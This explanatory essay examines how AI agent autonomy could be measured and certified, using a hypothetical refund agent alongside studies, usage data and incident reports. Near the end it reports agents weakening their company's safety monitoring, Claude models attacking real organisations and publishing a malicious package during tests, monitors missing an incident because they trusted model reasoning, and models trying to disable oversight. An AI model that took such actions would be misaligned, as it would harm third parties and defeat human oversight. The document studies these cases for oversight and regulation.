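*P*ₒ is the share of rater pairs that gave the same rating, averaged over the applications. *P*ₑ is the share that would agree if the raters assigned ratings at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values above about 0.6 count as "substantial" agreement.

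Overall, kappa was 0.64. It was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human involvement, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and only 0.30 for actions. The last figure looks alarming, but kappa falls when nearly everything belongs in one category, because raters who guessed would often match. The consensus ratings allow a rough estimate of the agreement behind three of the scores, on the assumption that the individual ratings followed the same proportions:

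| Attribute | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance | Estimated actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 0.67 | 38% | 80% |
| Human involvement | 0.65 | 54% | 84% |
| Actions | 0.30 | 68% | 78% |

On this estimate, two raters agreed about actions almost as often as about orchestration. But the low kappa suggests that they had trouble picking out the few applications that differed from the rest. Cihon and colleagues attribute this difficulty to developers writing their own tools or adding other frameworks, so that AutoGen's settings no longer show everything an agent can do.

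The result for human involvement is more encouraging for a checkpoint based on consent, but it comes from ten applications rated by three researchers on the same project. A different rating for one or two applications would change the figure noticeably. The result also doesn't show how well commercial auditors would agree about software whose developers had a reason to make the agent look supervised.

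### What the settings and the code leave out

A setting's name can overstate how much human oversight it provides. With "always", an AutoGen agent asks for human input after each step, but if the developer has also configured an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay even if nobody responds. An assessor who saw only the word "always" would wrongly conclude that the agent continues only with a person's approval.

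Applications with several agents are harder to rate. In two of the ten, Dream Team and GraphRAG, one sub-agent consulted a human but the sub-agents that carried out the work did not. The published criteria put such applications in the middle category, but the consensus table gives GraphRAG the lowest autonomy rating for human involvement and Dream Team the highest.

An inspector could make the opposite mistake with the refund agent. Its approval rule applies only to payments, so a developer might write that rule into the payment tool and set "human_input_mode" to "never". An inspector who checked only that setting could conclude that the agent runs without human input, even though an employee approves every refund.

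Reading the code more closely would catch all of these cases, but some facts aren't in the code. Cihon and colleagues point out that inspection misses behaviour that emerges only in complex environments, an agent's adjustments to its user, and the effects of outside data sources or network failures. Inspection also can't show whether the user is competent to supervise. For platforms such as AutoGen Studio, which let customers build their own agents, much of the relevant configuration doesn't exist until a customer creates it.

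Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They suggest that the answer depends on which actions require approval. A rule that names the actions that require approval, such as payments, removes the need to rank the two agents.

### Inspection at a larger scale

Cihon and colleagues hoped to extend their method to all open-source AutoGen applications with the help of AI graders. Later studies have inspected far more software, but they looked for controls and dangerous operations rather than assigning autonomy levels.

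Approval controls are common. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined the code, configuration, documentation and tests of 157 popular open-source agents. Of these, 152 had several routes to similar powers, and 142 of those 152 had some form of approval or authorisation control. However, developers did not always apply a control to every equivalent route. Google's Gemini CLI, for instance, can act through a command line, files, a browser and outside extensions, and each route needs its own check or a shared one.

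The same weakness could easily affect the refund agent. Suppose its payment tool requires an employee's approval, but the agent also has a browser in which the shop's bank account is already open, so it could send money without approval. An inspector who checked only the payment tool would wrongly report that a person approves every payment. Dai and colleagues claim only that a control exists in the code, not that it works after deployment.

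Automated scanners can process large numbers of repositories. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) analysed 10,008 public code repositories and found configuration files for AI agents in 846 of them. A scanner in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) processed 67 agent repositories without a failure and flagged 23,866 places where the code might perform a security-sensitive operation, about 356 per repository. The paper treats these as candidates and counts a behaviour as confirmed only after reproducing it in a controlled run. A regulator could use such a scanner to decide where to look, but someone would still have to trace which flagged operations can send money and whether each one waits for approval.

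### Grading an agent by the help it needs

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept code inspection as a preliminary step that needs few resources, but object that it doesn't capture how an agent and its user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent works through a set of tasks with a human or AI user on standby.

The tester first chooses a threshold, *T*, for the share of tasks that the agent must complete. The agent then attempts the tasks alone, and if it reaches *T* it is at L5, the highest level. If it falls short, the user gives the kind of help typical of L4, such as approving or rejecting actions. If the agent still falls short, further rounds add consultation (L3), shared work (L2) and finally direction by the user (L1). The user records the help given in each round, and the tester assigns a level based on the record for the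 round in which the agent first reaches *T*.

With invented figures for the refund agent, a test on 200 past complaints might go like this:

| Round | The employee's part | Complaints resolved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| L5 | None | 176 (88%) |
| L4 | Approves or rejects each proposed refund | 186 (93%) |
| L3 | Also answers the agent's questions about evidence and policy | 192 (96%) |

If *T* is 95 percent, the refund agent is at L3, because it needed an employee to answer questions. It would be at L4 if *T* were 90 percent and at L5 if *T* were 85 percent. The agent is the same in each case, so a regulator using this test would have to fix the threshold and the tasks. A second set of complaints might also produce a different level because of sampling error. With 192 successes in 200 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 92 to 98 percent.

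A full evaluation takes a lot of resources, since an L1 agent has to go through five rounds. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects, then reducing the user's help if the agent succeeds and increasing it if the agent fails.

### The capable agent that always asks

Suppose a better model raises the refund agent's unassisted success rate to 97 percent. The agent now passes the opening round and counts as L5. But the shop hasn't changed its approval setting, so an employee still has to approve every refund. The test has detected an improvement in capability, which Feng and colleagues define as separate from autonomy.

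The problem arises because Feng and colleagues describe what the test should measure in two ways. They first describe it as the involvement an agent *requests* in order to succeed, but their procedure measures the minimum involvement the agent *needs*. An agent that could work alone but asks before every payment requests a lot of involvement despite needing none.

They could reply that the tester should leave the product's approval rule in place. With no employee present, the agent could not send a refund and would fail the opening round. Once the employee began approving payments, it would pass at L4, the correct level. But the published procedure doesn't specify this, and it describes the opening round as a test of the agent's "fully autonomous capabilities", which suggests letting the agent finish the job. The result is even less certain if the model is only instructed to ask. When nobody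 answers, it may wait or go ahead, and the level would depend on which it did.

The test makes a more serious error with a weak agent. It rates the version that resolved 88 percent of complaints alone at L3, because that version needs a consultant to reach 95 percent. But if a careless shop runs it on the log-only setting, there is no consultant, and the agent sends out its mistakes unchecked. A safeguard that began at L4 would not apply to this agent but would apply to the better one, even though every payment the better one makes needs approval.

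Lassiter and Bent observe that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, and assisted evaluation only partly avoids this problem. A tester could correct it by running the product exactly as the shop will deploy it and recording which payments wait for consent. The tester would then repeat the run with the employee absent to see which payments still go out. The share of payments made without consent would measure autonomy, and the success rate would be a separate result.

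Assisted evaluation would still help decide how much supervision to provide. If the test shows that an agent needs a consultant and the shop gives it only someone to read its logs, the shop knows it is supervising the agent too little.

### Why a 27-hour time horizon is not an autonomy level

The best-known measurements of agents come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR expresses its results in units of time, and people sometimes read them as levels of autonomy for that reason. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50%-task-completion time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

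To find it, METR has people with relevant expertise attempt a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from task length. In a simple form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50 percent time horizon and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer.

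The original work put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

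A time horizon measures the difficulty of the work a model can do, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can or may work unattended for 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* answers "No" to the question of whether a horizon is the length of time agents can act autonomously. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than a person would. METR lets every agent work by itself in a test environment, so the amount of autonomy is the same for all models and METR can compare their capabilities.

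An appendix to the paper by Cihon and colleagues shows how easily the length of task a model can complete gets confused with how independently it is allowed to act. It lists task length among several existing autonomy scales, with day-long tasks at level 4 and tasks of a week or a month at level 5. On that scale, a model with a 27-hour horizon would be at about level 4 even in a product that asked for permission before every action.

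A long horizon also doesn't show that removing the approval step is sensible. A METR note (2026) warns that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more. If the curve's slope, β, were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours, and 98 percent of the time only on tasks of about 33 minutes. Even these estimates are optimistic given the data, because the curve doesn't fit the extremes separately, as the same note explains. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths.

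Horizons also vary by type of work. In follow-up research, METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. A horizon measured on programming problems would be poor evidence about a refund agent that must judge photographs of cracked kettles.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Advancing from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than advancing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Anyone setting a capability trigger at a particular number of hours would need to know where it falls on this scale.

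### A certificate for the maximum level

Feng and colleagues want a third party to certify an agent's level, whereas carmakers declare their own SAE levels. Their proposed "autonomy certificate" is a digital document stating the maximum level at which an agent can operate. It applies only to an agent with a particular technical specification, including its model, instructions and tools, in a particular environment. A government agency, a company or a nonprofit such as METR could issue the certificate.

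To apply for a certificate, the developer gives the issuer a working copy of the agent on a private system and an "autonomy case", modelled on the safety case that California now requires from makers of automated cars. An autonomy case sets out objectives, arguments that the agent meets them, the evidence and the conditions under which the argument holds. It has to show that the agent behaves at a given level "and no higher", which is different from showing that the agent is safe. The issuer runs its own tests, then either grants the certificate or asks for a revised agent or a better case.

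The agent would carry the certificate in its metadata, where other developers and agents could read it. Feng and colleagues expect this to help developers combine agents that work well together, and to help evaluators choose what to examine. For an agent at L4 or L5, evaluators would concentrate on its long-term planning, and for one at L2 or L3, on how it decides when to consult its user. A reader of the certificate would also need proof that the running agent matches the certified one. A digital signature can show who issued the certificate, but it can't by itself show that the agent is unchanged.

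Certifying an agent's maximum level would let a regulator treat any uncertified agent as L5, since every agent is at L5 or below. The regulator could then require the strictest safeguards until the developer proved that a lower level applied. A developer without convincing evidence would face more precaution, whereas under the driving rules a manufacturer could gain from an unverified claim to a low level. Feng and colleagues don't discuss this advantage.

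Assisted evaluation can't prove that an agent won't act at L5, as an L4 certificate requires. If the refund agent resolves only 88 percent of complaints alone, the test shows that it can't succeed at L5, but it could still act at that level. Conversely, a very capable agent would pass the opening round and might never qualify for an L4 certificate, however strictly its code held payments.

The certificate also needs more detail than a level. Feng and colleagues' examples of technical specifications don't include approval thresholds, so an employee could raise the refund threshold from $200 to $10,000 and the agent could still count as L4. A useful certificate would list which actions need a person's approval and above what amounts.

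Changes to the agent's specification or environment can invalidate the certificate. Feng and colleagues give the examples of a new tool for altering a database and a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer would then have to submit an updated agent and case, though the issuer could review small changes faster. California has a similar list of changes that require new approval for a driverless car, but agents change more often. If a shop rents its model from another company, that company may update it overnight.

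*Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, would withdraw autonomy automatically. It has five levels, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended, and an agent earns each level for a class of tasks by meeting set requirements. At the highest level, these include a signed record of where each piece of software came from and a log that auditors can replay. An agent drops to a lower level if repeated tests or evidence from actual use show that its performance has fallen below a threshold, for example after a model upgrade. *Soei* uses performance to decide how much autonomy an agent should have, while an autonomy case must show that the agent will stay within the autonomy it has, so an agent could pass either assessment and fail the other.

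### What could prove a maximum

Suppose the shop considers two versions of the refund agent. In the *instructed* version, the model has instructions to ask an employee before making any payment. In the *enforced* version, a separate program holds the bank credentials and sends money only if an employee has approved that payee and amount. A tester runs both versions on 3,000 complaints, and neither makes a payment without approval.

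The test results are identical, but they support different conclusions. For the instructed version, 3,000 runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.1 percent. If the shop makes 60,000 refunds a year, that could mean 60 unapproved payments. This estimate assumes that real complaints resemble the test complaints, and a fraudster will deliberately write one that differs. More tests without a failure would lower the figure, but they could not prove that the agent always asks for approval.

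In the enforced version, the program that guards the credentials blocks any payment without an approval, whatever the model writes. An assessor can read that program, try every kind of request it accepts and perhaps prove mathematically that it never pays without an approval. The tests only confirm what the assessor can learn this way. Because the argument doesn't depend on how the model behaves, it still holds if the model is replaced. A certificate based on it would need renewal when somebody changed the payment program, the credentials or the agent's tools, and much less often otherwise.

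The enforced version must still meet several conditions. No other tool may have access to the bank account. The uneven controls that Dai and colleagues found would be a problem here. The agent must not be able to approve its own requests, change the threshold or run code with the shop's credentials. Unanswered requests must expire. An assessor can check all of these conditions by examining ordinary software and access rights, without predicting what a language model will do.

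Developers can already build agents this way. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the level of autonomy as a setting in the software around the model, which an operator can vary by task, tool and company policy. It identifies three common arrangements: approval before an action, review afterwards, and "escalation triggers" that stop an otherwise independent agent when they detect a particular risk. Only some escalation triggers could support a certificate. For example, code can reliably stop every payment above $200, but a rule that stops the agent when its confidence is low can fail, because the confidence estimate may be high when the agent is wrong.

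Testers need separate evidence that agents follow written instructions. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examines this for coding agents, whose instructions developers often leave in special files. The researchers identify instructions they can check against the finished work, then look for signs of compliance in the code changes that agents submit. This method works for an instruction to add a test for each new function, but much less well for an instruction to ask before acting, because the finished code may look the same whether or not the agent asked.

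Code works best for enforcing a requirement that a person consent to an action. It is less useful for separating the lower levels, which depend on who plans the work and how well the agent consults. A program can stop an agent from starting until its user approves a plan, but can't make it recognise that the user would have wanted a say in some later choice. An autonomy case for L2 or L3 would therefore rest largely on tests of how the model usually behaves, which have the same statistical limits as tests of the instructed refund agent. Certificates would be more reliable for claims such as "no payment above $200 without an employee's approval" than for claims that an agent behaves as a collaborator.

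Even a perfectly enforced approval step depends on the person approving. Feng and colleagues warn that users may approve actions without thinking, and that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to accept risky actions. If employees stopped refusing anything, the payment program would still record each approval and work exactly as certified. Only records of how employees use the agent could reveal the problem.

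## Measuring autonomy in use

Companies that supply AI agents hold records of what the agents did, which actions a person approved and when someone stepped in. These records can show whether people use an agent at its declared autonomy level. In February 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of millions of interactions between people and agents built on its Claude models. The study uses "autonomy" informally to mean how far an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight.

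### Anthropic's two sets of records

One set of records came from Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Because Anthropic makes both the product and the model, it could follow each session from beginning to end. It divided sessions into turns, each of which starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

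The other set was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. This sample covers far more kinds of agent, but Anthropic could examine each call only on its own. If the online shop's refund agent ran on Claude, Anthropic would see the call to the payment tool but could not reliably link it to the earlier order look-up, or see whether the shop then held the payment for an employee to review.

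The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic points out that the rise was smooth, whereas better models alone would have produced a jump at each release. The company suggests that users also came to trust the agent more and gave it more ambitious work.

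People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people who had reached 750. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong.

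That explanation is plausible, but others also fit the data. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Interrupting an agent is also a weaker control than approving its actions, because it happens after the agent has begun to act. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but a shop that interrupts its refund agent a minute after a payment may not get the money back.

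Claude Code also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). Only 11 percent of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action, so users were more often asked to choose an approach than to approve a particular step.

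In the API sample, 73 percent of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for the most complex, possibly because approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many.

### Why these numbers don't give an autonomy level

Turn length is a poor measure of autonomy. A faster model does the same work in less time, and so does an agent that divides the work among sub-agents. Under the log-only setting, the refund agent might settle a complaint in 20 seconds with no human involvement. A coding agent might spend half an hour reading a large program, then wait for permission to change one line. Turn length also can't be compared with METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task would take a person.

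For the API figures, Anthropic sampled calls, so an agent that edits 200 files counts 200 times as much as one that sends a single email. The share of agents that have a human involved could therefore be far from the 73 percent measured for calls.

Anthropic had Claude itself rate the autonomy of each call from 1 to 10, alongside a separate risk score, without fixed criteria for each number. Staff couldn't inspect the underlying data because of privacy rules, but they checked the method on internal data where they could. Anthropic regards the scores as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements, so a regulator couldn't place a checkpoint at a score of, say, 7.

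The manual checks also showed that Claude sometimes reported a human who wasn't there, though it was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved. For example, Claude might count a customer whose message the agent was only sorting. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. Claude could also miss a human, since an employee who approves refunds in a separate accounting program would not appear in the transcript.

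### Later data from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measured who makes the decisions in Claude Code sessions. It used a model to identify the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Each prompt led to about ten actions, but this fell to about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions and rose to 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

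This measure is closer to an autonomy level than duration is, because scales such as Feng, McDonald and Zhang's depend heavily on who plans the work. It still doesn't show whether anyone approved a particular action. It also leaves out non-interactive use, in which no person takes part in the session. Anthropic describes such use as a substantial share of activity, and it is probably where human involvement is lowest.

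OpenAI has published data on Codex, its agent for coding and other work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) added up how long each person's agents ran in a day. The median OpenAI employee who used Codex on 11 June 2026 had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, because they ran several agents at once.

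The 71 hours can't be compared with Anthropic's 45 minutes because Anthropic timed single turns, while Johnston and colleagues added up overlapping turns and counted gaps of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses. Neither figure measures how many actions a person approved. OpenAI has also reported that more than 70 percent of Codex users in May 2026 delegated a task that would take a person over an hour, but that figure measures the difficulty of the work.

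Data on how many agents people run at once are more useful for judging supervision, because a person supervising five agents has less attention for each, even if the approval settings stay the same. Nearly 29 percent of the OpenAI employees using Codex ran five or more agents at once at some point during one week. About two-thirds of outside users never ran two at once.

### How often approval is real control

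Requiring approval gives people control over an agent only if they sometimes refuse. Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure for the same product was 93 percent. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most requests are routine and a perfectly attentive user might also approve 97 percent of them.

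Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which the correct response was always to refuse. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

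The testers had no code of their own at stake, so programmers may be more careful in their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing these prompts with an automated check. But the decline over a session fits what *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention after clicking "approve" many times.

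If the shop's employees did no better than the testers, removing the approval step would let through only about 14 more of every 100 fraudulent refunds.

Developers' accounts also suggest that much approval is routine. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully, about a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing each request defeats the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

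Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67 percent did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70 percent against 43 percent). That difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

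Their survey also asked how much autonomy developers gave their agents. Developers who gave more tended to look less closely at the approval requests they still received. Those requests may therefore offer less protection than the autonomy setting suggests.

However, people do refuse when they have something to evaluate and a reason to examine it. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual requests, though many of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a danger averted. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 percent of respondents said they more carefully checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

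Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also caught far more than Anthropic's testers. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which went beyond what it was supposed to do. Participants who reviewed actions one by one approved 40 percent of the overreaching actions they saw in prompts and refused the other 60 percent. They probably did better partly because supervising the agent was their whole task and the day was short. Participants who had first written their own rules for the agent approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions that still reached them. This doesn't show that writing rules made people less careful, because their rules had already determined which actions reached them.

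A regulator that relied on human approval would therefore need to know how often people refuse actions that they should refuse. Neither the overall approval rate nor the approval setting shows this.

### How the level changes after release

Users gradually loosen their approval settings without necessarily meaning to change the agent's autonomy level. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python to run, and such a program can do almost anything on the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. Someone relying on the setting's name, "ask before each command", could badly overestimate how often Claude Code asks.

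The supplier can change the level too. When Anthropic introduced an optional "auto mode", it said Claude Code asked for approval of every file write and command by default (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In this mode, an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A person has to approve actions again only if the classifier blocks three in a row or 20 in a session.

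Business customers kept the old default for longer. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions also start in manual mode when a script runs the agent and nobody has set a mode. Two copies of the same product could be at different autonomy levels on the same day, depending on the customer's plan or how the session began.

A classifier's approval is not human consent, so the new default moved many users across the delegation boundary, the point at which an action can run without a person approving it. This happened without a new model or any action by the users. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6 percent for the testers. A scheme that counted only human consent would record a large increase in autonomy even though, on this evidence, protection against such commands improved.

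Anthropic concluded from its February study that autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The model contributes by stopping to ask, the user by approving and interrupting, and the product through its available and default settings. The survey by Wu and colleagues supports the claim that users affect autonomy. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in reported autonomy, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1 percent, and most of the variation remained unexplained.

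This makes it hard to fix a level before release. If the level describes the product's *default*, the next update can make it wrong. If it describes the *maximum*, every product that lets users turn approval off will get the top level, even if few users do so. When a product has several settings, its designers choose only the range of levels, and the level within that range depends on each deployment.

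A limit that users can't change, such as an approval requirement enforced by the payment program, avoids this problem. Other claims about an agent's autonomy level need rechecking whenever the way it is used changes.

Asking users to report an agent's autonomy level would take less work than checking records, but users may not know the level. Wu and colleagues first based their survey question on the five user roles that Feng and colleagues proposed. Test respondents found the options hard and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a simple scale from close supervision to independent work.

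### Autonomy granted and autonomy taken

Most of these data concern *granted* autonomy, which is what people's settings, permissions and instructions allow an agent to do without consulting them. An agent has *taken* autonomy when it does more than people allowed, for example if the shop tells its refund agent to ask about payments above $200 but the agent sends $450 without asking.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of real cases, scores each case for deception and for "overreach", meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Twenty-five of the incidents involve both. The agent did not effectively disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs in any of them, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all.

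Tests before release can miss such behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long-running tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. In limited internal use, it failed in some ways that the existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access until it had added new tests and monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

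Granted autonomy is harder to distinguish from taken autonomy when the people in charge are mistaken about what they have granted. This happened in cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026, and it later found a fourth incident, from January.

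The instructions described the test environment incorrectly even before any model acted. An assessor who relied on them would have recorded that the agent was confined to a sealed test, but trying the connection would have shown that it was open. An autonomy certificate for a sealed environment would not have covered these runs, because they took place in one with an open connection.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had been told that nothing around them was real. In September 2026 Anthropic revised this view. It found that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. The models differed considerably:

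- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The instructions hadn't said which systems were in scope. When researchers reran parts of the test with clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but in reruns stronger evidence of the real internet made little difference to its actions until that evidence was unambiguous.
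- An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. In most reruns from the same point, however, it continued the attack.

Opus 4.7 acted partly within the autonomy it had been given, because nobody had clearly told it where to stop. Mythos 5 came closer to taking autonomy, because its actions depended so little on whether its stated reason for them was true. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate, clearer case from the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it used that access for actions they had not authorised.

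The incidents also show a weakness in using AI to measure autonomy from records. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the transcripts, those that reviewed the model's written reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. The February usage study also relied on a model to read transcripts. To detect taken autonomy, an assessor needs some records that the agent doesn't write, such as network logs or bank statements.

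The shop could compare its bank statement with the approvals held by its payment program. Suppose the $200 threshold is in force and one month's statement lists 5,003 refunds. Of these, 4,100 were below the threshold, so the shop had allowed the agent to send them alone. The other 903 were above it, and all but three have a matching approval. Granted autonomy covers 82 percent of refunds, and the shop would need to investigate the three unmatched payments, because either the agent bypassed the rule or the rule failed. To learn whether the 900 approvals provided any control, the manager could add 50 invalid claims to the employee's queue, with the payments disabled, and count how many the employee refuses.

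## Whether risk rises with autonomy

The shop's records can show that 82 percent of refunds go out without an employee's approval, but not whether this makes the agent more dangerous. Any scheme that adds safeguards at higher autonomy levels assumes that greater autonomy brings greater risk. Mitchell and colleagues defend a strong version of this assumption in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*.

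### The argument against full autonomy

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- The more autonomous an agent is, the more control people cede to it.
- Ceding control raises the risks to people, above all to their safety.
- A fully autonomous agent could override human control, which removes the means of correcting it.
- Developers should therefore not build fully autonomous agents.

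The conclusion allows for semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control. Mitchell and colleagues think these offer a better balance of benefit and risk. They give the example of a false alarm in 1980, when computer systems showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

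The researchers support the second premise with a review of what others had written about agents. They collected statements from industry surveys, case studies, product marketing and news articles, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values. They then judged how each value is affected as an agent moves up their five levels, which depend on how much of the program the model controls.

They found that greater autonomy brings both benefits and risks for five values. A more autonomous agent can assist its user more, but may also replace workers. It can save time, or waste it if someone has to trace a long chain of errors. It can tailor information to a user's needs while reinforcing the user's prejudices. For equity, it might make meetings fairer but also lead to job losses. For sustainability, it might help find new climate solutions, but the models consume energy. They concluded that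 risk rises with autonomy for the remaining nine values, including safety, privacy, security and accuracy.

These are reasoned judgements, and the review doesn't count incidents or estimate how likely any harm is. Its classifications are also not entirely consistent. The main text lists greater autonomy as having mixed effects on equity and increasing the risks of humanlikeness, while a table in the appendix has these two the other way round. The classifications for safety, privacy and security, which matter most to the argument, are the same in both.

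A bigger problem is that the review often increases an agent's access along with its autonomy. The appendix gives a fully autonomous agent unrestricted access to data, and the main text warns that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. Both dangers depend on the agent's permissions. An agent that writes and runs its own code on an isolated computer, with no bank account and no personal data, is at the top of the scale but can't cause either harm.

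*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different definition. It uses three levels from a 1990 model of intelligent control: a system achieves objectives that people set, adapts to changes in its environment, or develops its own objectives. A fully autonomous system is at the third level and has no responsible human oversight. The refund agent wouldn't qualify as fully autonomous even on the log-only setting, because the shop still sets its goal.

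This definition gives a clearer reason why correction might fail. A system that has replaced its original goal may treat human control as an obstacle. Adewumi and colleagues cite tests in which models pushed hard to pursue a goal tried to disable their oversight. But several of their 12 arguments, such as those about bias, job losses and security weaknesses, apply to AI at any level of autonomy. They cite Mitchell and colleagues for the general claim that risk rises with autonomy, so the two papers are not independent evidence for it.

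They also cite a count of AI incidents reported in the international media, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then climbed above 600 after February 2023. The rise began a few months after the chatbot ChatGPT launched, and probably had more to do with growth in the number of people using AI and journalists writing about it than with autonomy.

One of their examples weakens the case for drawing the line at full autonomy. They write that lethal weapons at only the middle level, without responsible oversight, would be enough to threaten humanity's existence. Such a system is dangerous because of the weapon it controls, and a safeguard that began at the top level would not cover it.

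### Which coding agents are fully autonomous?

Mitchell and colleagues' argument is about agents that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", and how many agents it covers depends almost entirely on how that phrase is interpreted.

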